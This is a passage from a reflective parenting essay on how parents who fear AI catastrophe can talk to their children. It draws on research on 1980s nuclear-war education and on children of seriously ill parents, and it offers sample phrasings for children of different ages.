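This tells the child why the parent is quiet, which adult will help, and what happens next. It says "something in the news" because a child who hasn't heard about AI catastrophe doesn't need to learn about it as the explanation for a parent's bad mood. If the child asks what the news was, the parent should answer honestly, in words that suit the child's age.

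The same feeling can burden the child if the parent adds "I don't know what I'd do without you" or cries until the child offers a hug. A hug is fine, but a child who starts checking on their mother every evening, or stops mentioning AI because it makes her sad, has taken on looking after her. Ruth Stein observes that many children hide their worries to protect their parents, which suggests that this is easy to miss.

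Waters's advice is gentler than her results might suggest. She says in Washington State University's *Everything is not fine* that parents should give themselves permission to be frustrated and emotional, and that her biggest fear was that the study would give them another thing to stress about. Her caution is sensible, because an experiment in which parents hid all their feelings for a few minutes doesn't show that an occasional brave face harms a child.

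### When the fear gets in the way of care

A parent should see a doctor or therapist, not just talk to a friend, if fear about AI has kept them awake for weeks, if they can't get through bedtime without crying, if they keep reading the news while a child is trying to talk to them, if they are drinking to stop thinking about it, or if they have begun to see no point in school, dentists or birthdays. A parent who thinks about suicide, or about harming the children to spare them something worse, needs emergency help the same day.

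Therapists are hearing about AI, and Coleman expects the number of anxious clients to rise steeply in the coming years. Mark Wilkes describes the anxiety as a kind of vertigo that comes from wondering whether each new advance will help people or hurt them. But no therapist seems to have published, let alone tested, a treatment designed for parents who fear AI catastrophe.

Parents don't have to wait for a specialist, because cognitive behavioural therapy can help someone who spends four hours a day checking for bad news, whether the news is about AI or a virus. But a therapist could make the mistake of treating the belief itself as the illness. A parent who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% may have read more about it than the therapist has, and won't feel understood if the therapist starts by saying it can't happen. A parent can reasonably ask at the first appointment, "Can you help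 me live with this without our having to agree on how likely it is?"

A good treatment would also leave the parent free to act. A parent who has recovered from panic may still want to campaign for slower AI development, and will probably do it better when rested.

### When parents disagree

Two parents can disagree about what to tell their child. In *My Teenage Son Thinks the World Is Falling Apart*, a 2024 essay for The New York Times, the American journalist Jake Halpern describes himself as an optimist and his wife, Kasia, who grew up in communist Poland, as blunt. When their sons were toddlers and asked about death, he hesitated. Kasia told them that she and their father would die and that someday they would too, and the boys cried.

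Kasia's reasons came from her own childhood. Her father died of cancer when she was ten, and nobody had told her he was ill. A year later, a nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Her mother and stepfather told the children as much as they knew. They could find only two doses of iodine, which protects the thyroid from radiation, and they gave those to her and her brother. She now wants her sons to be prepared if something terrible happens.

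Their younger son, Lucian, was 15 when Halpern wrote. He thought the world was falling apart, listing climate change, power cuts, Ukraine and Gaza, and said that nuclear war was inevitable. Halpern couldn't think of a reply, because he had been coming to the same conclusion and knew they would both recognise a grand reassurance as a lie. He decided he had been wrong to keep playing things down, partly because it would undermine his sons' trust and partly because it hid from them how urgent the problems were. His new message is "Yes the world is broken, which is why you need to fix it."

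The first half of Halpern's change is easy to defend. Lucian was old enough to see through false cheerfulness, and he could at least talk to a father who agreed that things were bad. The second half is more doubtful. When Lucian answered that adults had broken the world and asked why he should be able to fix what they couldn't, Halpern could only tell him that he still had to try. This may inspire some teenagers, but it asks a 15-year-old to carry a problem that his parents admit is beyond them. "A lot of people are trying to fix it, and you can join them if you want to" would be just as honest and less of a burden.

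The essay doesn't mention AI or say whether Lucian felt better after his father changed. It also can't show that his mother's bluntness was good for him, since he grew up with both parents and was fatalistic anyway. Her best example of honesty differs from AI in an important way, because her parents could tell her the truth about Chernobyl and then give her a pill.

Researchers know little about what happens when one parent is alarmed and the other is calm. Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues point out that children in experiments usually see one parent's reaction, while at home they may see two that conflict. The calm parent might reassure the child, or the child might conclude that one parent is lying.

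Parents who disagree about AI don't have to settle on one estimate before they speak. They can agree privately on a few facts, such as that experts disagree and that nothing is happening tonight, and then be open about the rest. A mother who is more worried than her husband could tell a ten-year-old:

> "Dad thinks this is very unlikely. I'm more worried than he is. We've talked about it a lot, and neither of us knows for sure. We both want you to ask us about it, and you'll still have football on Saturday."

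This also shows the child that two people can disagree about something frightening and still get along, which is useful to know when experts disagree about AI risk too. It works only if the parents don't use the child to win the argument. "Tell your father what you read about AI" uses the child to support one parent's side, and "Don't tell Mum we talked about this" leaves the child to keep a secret alone. If one parent wants to explain the risk and the other wants to wait, it's better for them to argue about that behind a closed door after the child is asleep.

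## Should a parent raise the subject before the child does?

Parents can have good reasons for telling a child about AI catastrophe before the child has asked about it or shown signs of having heard of it, and good reasons for waiting. Parents who never raise the subject first can still be honest by answering truthfully when the child asks. Waiting is also easier to undo, because a parent can bring up the subject later but can't make a child forget it.

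The closest evidence comes from the 1980s, when Americans argued over whether to teach schoolchildren about nuclear war, and from families who had to decide whether to tell a child that someone was dying.

### Reasons to speak first

The most common argument for raising it first is that children will hear about AI catastrophe anyway, and it's better if they hear about it from a parent. A teenager with a phone almost certainly will hear about it, given how far Jacob Coxon's post spread. Most children knew about nuclear war by their early teens, even without social media. *The Psychosocial Impact of Nuclear Development on Youth* (Hargraves, 1984) reports that 93% of 732 students surveyed in Burnaby, near Vancouver, knew about nuclear issues by the age of 13, mostly through the media. Younger children are less certain to hear. In a 1980 Harvard study, 40% of the students had thought about nuclear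 war before they were 12, so more than half either hadn't or didn't remember doing so.

Beardslee observed that children often learned about the nuclear threat from the media or other children, with no adult to help them. A parent who raises the subject can choose the moment, correct mistakes and be there if the child worries later. But parents are also more convincing, which weakens the argument that children should hear it from them. In Field's experiments, children believed frightening information from adults but not from another child, so a nine-year-old might dismiss a classmate's story about killer AI and believe the same story from her father.

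How soon a parent finds out what the child has heard probably matters more than who speaks first. A parent loses little by waiting if the child would come home and ask, but many children wouldn't. *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (Schell, 1986) cites international research in which young people who were anxious about nuclear war rarely told adults.

Another argument is that children take their parents' silence to mean the subject is forbidden. Herbert Wagner, a former headmaster who led the American group Educators for Social Responsibility, found that students thought about nuclear issues much as they did about sex, with "no permission to talk about them at the dinner table". The psychologist Susan Clayton, quoted by Cripps, says a child whose parents avoid talking about climate change will still know there is a problem and "will just think this isn't something parents can help with".

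Clayton is describing a child who already knows. A six-year-old who has never heard of superintelligence doesn't notice that her parents aren't discussing it. The subject starts to seem forbidden to her later, when she has heard something about it and sees the adults stop talking as she comes in.

Cripps argues for early conversations partly because children already live with the problems. In her example, a boy at school told a girl that "boys go first", and the girl was experiencing sexism whether or not her mother explained it. That is a good reason to explain sexism to a small child, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

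Parents also worry that a child who finds out later will trust them less. The loss of trust probably depends on the child's age and on what the parents did in the meantime. A twelve-year-old who learns that her mother was worried about AI when she was five will usually understand why nobody mentioned it. A seventeen-year-old who discovers that her parents stopped saving for her education because they doubted she would need it has a real grievance. These judgments are common sense, not research findings. Research on parents' lies is a poor guide here because these parents kept quiet but did not lie.

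Finally, an older child may have a claim to information that bears on her own future. Wilson (1983) made a civic version of this argument in *The Schools Must Teach Nuclear-Weapons Issues*, writing that public schools exist partly to prepare young people to judge public questions. A sixteen-year-old who will vote in two years has a good claim to know the argument about AI. She can read all of it without her parents, but only they can tell her what they believe.

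### Reasons to wait

Mowshowitz's objection that a child can't do anything with the information is strongest for young children. But some children want to understand a danger even if they can't reduce it. When Wagner asked a fourth-grader why schools should teach about nuclear war, the boy reluctantly answered, "So that when we all get blown away, we'll know why."

The more serious objection is that a parent may create fear where there was none. Parents' warnings clearly can frighten children, at least about unfamiliar animals. In an early survey that Schell describes, Milton Schwebel questioned more than 3,000 students around the time of the Berlin and Cuban crises. Those who knew most about the effects of nuclear war were more likely to say they were afraid, but better-informed students were also more optimistic about peace. The survey can't show that learning about the bomb scared students,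 since fear may have led them to read about it, but it does suggest that an informed child can be both more afraid and more hopeful.

A parent who expects catastrophe may also be wrong, as others have been before. Thousands of Americans waited for Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a date calculated by followers of the preacher William Miller, and many Californian teenagers in the 1980s expected a nuclear war that never came. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date. They are weaker evidence about whether extinction could happen at all, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

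The chance that a parent is wrong about the danger is mainly a reason not to sound certain. If nothing happens, "Experts disagree about whether AI could become very dangerous" will still have been true, but a parent who said "You probably won't grow up" will have told a child something terrible for no reason. A young child may hear the first statement as the second, which is a reason to wait until the child can tell them apart. Parents who think the danger is nonsense could be wrong too, but their children lose little by not hearing about it at six.

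The last reason is that childhood is worth protecting for its own sake. Advice to parents hasn't always reflected this. *Honey, You're Scaring the Kids* (Onion, 2014) cites the historians Peter Stearns and Timothy Haggerty, who found that Victorian experts saw fear as a useful obstacle that children should learn to overcome, while from around 1900 more experts advised parents to help children avoid it. Cripps adds that a sheltered childhood is a privilege, and quotes the comedian Tawny Newsome, who wrote that "Black children don't get to not understand racism."

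But a recent idea can still be right, and a parent who can give a child a few carefree years doesn't help other children by refusing to. The argument for waiting gets stronger the more pessimistic the parent is. If a father thinks his daughter may have only ten more years, the year she is six is a large part of her life. That gives him more reason not to spoil it, and he may be right to say nothing even if he is also right about AI.

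It does not follow that he should hide every sad or frightening fact. Most six-year-olds know that people die, and they still play.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

A blunt warning against raising the subject comes from within the community that worries about AI. In an EA Forum post, adekcz noted that many effective altruists were reaching the age when people have children, and that the philosopher William MacAskill had recommended having them. Raising a child is hard for everyone, adekcz wrote, but effective altruists have an extra opportunity to "mess it up" because they believe the world might end if they don't do enough.

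adekcz compares this with Jehovah's Witnesses and with mainstream religions that teach about Armageddon, and adds that the climate movement has its own share of the problem. The post is careful to say that effective altruism isn't a cult and that the similarity is limited to this one risk. It supports the comparison with links to an essay about religious trauma and a newspaper article about evangelical Christianity and the apocalypse.

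Personal accounts like these can show that some people suffered badly, but not how many, and people who left a religion unhappily have more reason to write about it than people who stayed or drifted away. It is also hard to know what caused the harm. A child in a strict apocalyptic church may fear hell as well as the end of the world, have few friends outside the church, and lose her family if she stops believing. No study seems to have separated the effect of expecting the end of the world from the effects of the rest of the upbringing, so nobody can say how that expectation would affect a child in an otherwise ordinary home.

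The comparison is still useful because a family could easily copy some parts of a religious upbringing. It could treat doubt as disloyalty, have no friends who disagree, or talk as if the only worthwhile life were one spent preventing catastrophe. A child whose parents believe the world might end "if we don't do enough" may decide that "we" includes her. Parents can check for these problems by asking themselves whether their daughter could say at dinner that she thinks the danger is exaggerated and still have a pleasant evening.

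AI also looks worse than religion because many believers expect the end of the world to be good for the faithful. A frightened child in such a faith can pray, behave well and hope to be among them, but a child who has learned only that AI might kill everyone has no similar source of comfort.

adekcz doesn't conclude that parents must stay silent. The post points out that the climate movement has written guides on how to talk to children, and that trauma is "not inevitable".

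### The fight over teaching nuclear war

The most public argument about raising a catastrophe with children who hadn't asked was over lessons in American schools. In 1983 the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, and the Union of Concerned Scientists published *Choices*, a set of lessons on nuclear war for junior high schools, where most students are 12 to 14. *The Scandal of Peace Education*, a hostile article in Commentary, describes the lessons in detail. The first began with a picture of a mushroom cloud and an account of Hiroshima that included a child's description. Later, students could draw circles on a map of their city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The guide advised teachers to admit their own fears so that students would do the same.

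President Reagan said the lessons had the effect of "frightening and brainwashing American schoolchildren". Conservatives weren't the only critics. The American Federation of Teachers, the other big teachers' union, also objected, according to Zimmerman's *The Strangelove Legacy*, a review of Phyllis La Farge's book of the same name.

Joseph Adelson, a psychologist, and Chester Finn, an education scholar who soon joined Reagan's Education Department, attacked the lessons in a 1985 article called "Terrorizing Children". According to Commentary's summary, they argued that psychiatrists had justified the lessons with surveys of frightened children, but that amateurs had conducted most of these surveys and even the others combined poor methods with a political purpose. Commentary adds that fear passes easily from adults to children, so the lessons could cause the fear they were meant to treat.

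In *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, Phyllis Schlafly, who led the conservative Eagle Forum, quotes letters from Chicago-area children aged 10 to 12 whose teachers had made them read *Warday*, a novel about a nuclear war. One child asked whether there was any way to avoid such a war, "because I haven't gotten past 14 yet". Another hoped to be lucky and die. Schlafly opposed such lessons and chose the letters herself, so they may be the most extreme ones, but it is hard to think of a good reason to give a ten-year-old that book.

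Supporters replied that children already feared nuclear war. In September 1983, three children testified about this fear to a committee of the House of Representatives, over strong objections from its Republican members. Jessica Fiedler, an 11-year-old from Iowa, said, "I want a future, too" (Mirga, 1983, *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears*). *Talking with your kids about war* (Ross, 1984) argued that adults cope by pushing nuclear war out of their minds, but children are less able to do this, so parents could not really shield them from the anxiety.

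In the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (1985), Wagner said that the last thing anyone wanted was to "instill fear where there is none". He then cited a study in which half of American high school students were deeply concerned about nuclear war. A teacher who shows a mushroom cloud to a whole class also shows it to the students who weren't deeply concerned. A parent has the advantage of being able to find out first whether their child is already worried.

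Adelson and Finn were right about some of the surveys, though not about the later and better ones. But even a perfect survey would have shown only how many children were afraid, not whether lessons would help them. Schell tested that more directly, using a course that schools in Burnaby were trying out. The course was meant to give pupils balanced information about nuclear issues and better ways of coping with it. She gave questionnaires to 199 grade-seven pupils, most of them about 12, before and after some of them took the course. Among those who took it, anxiety rose marginally and the sense of personal control rose significantly. A similar course for university students had no significant effect on either.

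So the course didn't frighten the pupils much, but it didn't calm them either. The gain in control is encouraging if it means that they felt less helpless, but less so if they came away thinking that a 12-year-old can prevent nuclear war. *Choices* encouraged that belief with a story about monkeys who learn to wash sweet potatoes. When the hundredth monkey learns, the habit supposedly spreads at once to the whole tribe, and the pupils read that they might be the "Hundredth Monkey" in preventing nuclear war. Commentary rightly calls this nonsense, and it is also a heavy responsibility to give a child. At a workshop that La Farge admired, girls pretended to hold the world in their arms, and most found it too heavy until the leader encouraged them to make it smaller.

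Wagner was the most prominent campaigner for nuclear education, but his views on young children were closer to those of its critics than either side's slogans suggested. He opposed teaching grammar-school children about nuclear weapons, though he wanted their teachers to be ready for questions and to teach skills such as negotiation. He thought young people wanted the facts from about seventh or eighth grade. Some school districts went further, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, required teachers to cover peace and nuclear war from kindergarten.

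### When somebody is dying

Parents who favour telling their children can point to research on serious illness, where openness has become the standard advice. As a young nurse in Sweden in the early 1990s, Ulrika Kreicbergs saw staff and families avoid talking about death with three dying boys, each trying to protect the others, and years later she studied the question.

Kreicbergs, Valdimarsdottir and colleagues (2004), in *Talking about death with children who have severe malignant disease*, tried to contact every parent in Sweden who had lost a child to cancer during several years of the 1990s. Of the 429 parents who answered the main question, 147 had talked with their child about death, and none regretted it. Among 258 who had not, 27% wished they had.

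This result measures how the parents felt years later, not how the conversation affected the child. The parents who talked may have been the ones whose children were easiest to talk to. Nearly three quarters of the parents who kept quiet did not regret it either.

The most useful finding for a parent wondering about AI is that parents who had sensed their child knew death was near had more than four times the odds of regretting their silence, compared with parents who hadn't sensed this. Those who had sensed it were also much more likely to have talked. EmpowHER (2004), a health website, noted an important omission: the study didn't report whether the parent or the child began the conversation. The study therefore can't show that parents should go first, though it does suggest that they should speak when the child already seems to know.

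Other studies concern children who are ill or whose parent is dying. *Important Aspects Influencing Delivery of Serious News in Pediatric Oncology*, a review of research on childhood cancer, cites evidence that children who learn their diagnosis and prognosis early are less anxious and depressed than those who learn later. *The perspectives of children and young people affected by parental life-limiting illness* combines many studies and concludes that children of all ages want to know about a parent's illness as soon as possible. *Children and adolescents' preferences for support when living with a dying parent* includes a Swedish survey of 48 children aged 7 to 19, many of whom had nobody in the family to talk to about their feelings.

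Fearnley and Boland (2019), in *Parental Life-Limiting Illness*, interviewed seven bereaved young people and 16 health professionals and also found a need for open, clear communication that suits the child's age. Although the samples are small and families who agree to take part may be more open than most, the studies reach similar conclusions. Some parents with cancer in *Communicating cancer to children* had the familiar fear that knowing more would make their children anxious, so they told them only what was strictly necessary, often practical details such as the next treatment.

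But children who want to know may not want to know everything. One child in the research on ill parents said, "I don't want to understand like everything to do with it." According to *A Qualitative Systematic Review About Children's Everyday Lives*, some teenagers looked for information, some received it passively, and others thought carefully about how much they were ready to hear.

Telling a child about a parent's terminal illness is much easier to justify than telling them about AI risk. The child of a dying mother can see that she is thinner, sleeps in the afternoon and goes to hospital, and if nobody explains why, the child is left to guess. Wolfe, a doctor who wrote an editorial to accompany Kreicbergs's study, made this point to CBS News: "Mystery is usually worse than the truth." This reason for telling doesn't apply to a six-year-old who has heard nothing about AI.

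The mother's death is also close to certain, and the child will learn of it even if nobody warns her. Telling the child beforehand gives her time to say goodbye and ask who will take her to school. An AI catastrophe may never happen, and a warning about it gives a child nothing comparable to do.

Two lessons still apply. A parent has a strong reason to speak when a child shows signs of already knowing something, and a child who is being told bad news should have some say in how much she hears.

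### Three children

If a six-year-old has heard nothing about AI catastrophe, her parents shouldn't raise it. The news would be no use to her, and she is unlikely to resent their silence later. They can prepare an answer in case she asks. They can also teach her something more general, as Wagner recommended for younger pupils. "Computers get things wrong sometimes, so people have to check them" is true and useful whatever happens. So is "You can ask me about anything, even scary things," provided they answer when she does.

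A twelve-year-old with a phone has quite possibly heard about AI catastrophe already, and she may be at a sensitive age. In Hargraves's survey, which Schell summarises, grade-seven students reported fear of nuclear war more often than any other grade. But three quarters of the students thought they had learned little or nothing about the issue at school, and 83% wanted to learn quite a bit or a lot.

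Her parents can ask before they tell, without putting the idea into her head:

> "There's been a lot about AI in the news. What do people at school say about it?"

If a child says that everyone is going to die in ten years, she has raised the subject herself, and her parents can answer her. If she says her friends use AI for homework, her parents can ask the sort of questions PBS News suggests and stop there for the day.

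If she spends much time on social media, I would favour a small warning within the next few weeks, even though it raises the subject:

> "You might see posts saying AI will kill everybody. Some experts are worried about that and others think it's very unlikely. If you see one and it bothers you, show me, even if it's late."

Hearing about AI catastrophe from a parent could frighten a child a little. But the conversation is much milder than what she would find by herself, and she learns that she can bring her fears to her parent.

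**A teenager whose parent campaigns publicly on AI.** He should hear it from the parent before the first interview, because he will have to deal with his friends' jokes and questions whether or not he is interested in AI. The parent could say:

> "I'm going on a podcast on Thursday, and I'm going to say that I think AI could kill a huge number of people. I wanted you to hear it from me. You don't have to agree with me or defend me."

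A parent who campaigns about AI risk wants to persuade people, and a son is easy to pressure. The parent should therefore also explain the best reasons for doubting the danger, or suggest a writer who thinks it is exaggerated. They should also ask their son before telling a story about him in public, because a line like "I do this for my son" may work well on a podcast but be unbearable for him at school.

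### What would change the answer

Whether a parent should raise the subject first usually depends more on the child and the family than on the parent's own estimate of the risk. A mother who puts the risk at 50% has more reason to campaign than one who puts it at 5%, but her six-year-old can't do any more with the information.

| Fact | What it changes |
|---|---|
| An older brother or sister already knows | Ask the younger child sooner, because the older one may tell |
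| A lesson, film or news event is about to bring it up | Ask that week what the child expects or has heard |
| The child has gone quiet, or avoids the subject of AI | Treat it as a possible sign of knowing, and ask gently |
| The child is already very anxious and probably hasn't heard | Wait, and ask a therapist if there is one |
| The parent can't yet talk about it calmly | Wait, or let another adult who is close to the child do it |
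| The family is moving, or a parent is leaving a job, because of AI | Give a child who is old enough to ask the true reason, briefly |

The decision is hardest with a very anxious child, who may be the most frightened by a parent's warning and the least able to cope with a post about AI catastrophe that she finds alone. Limiting what she sees online delays that discovery for a while, but probably not for years.

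When a parent raises the subject, the child may say, "I don't want to talk about it." As with the teenagers whose parents were dying, this can be a sensible way of managing bad news. It can also be an attempt to spare the parent, since some of those teenagers watched how the ill parent was feeling and held back their questions. A parent can say, "That's fine. I'm all right to talk about it whenever you want," and try again in a month or so, perhaps in the car, where they don't have to look at each other.
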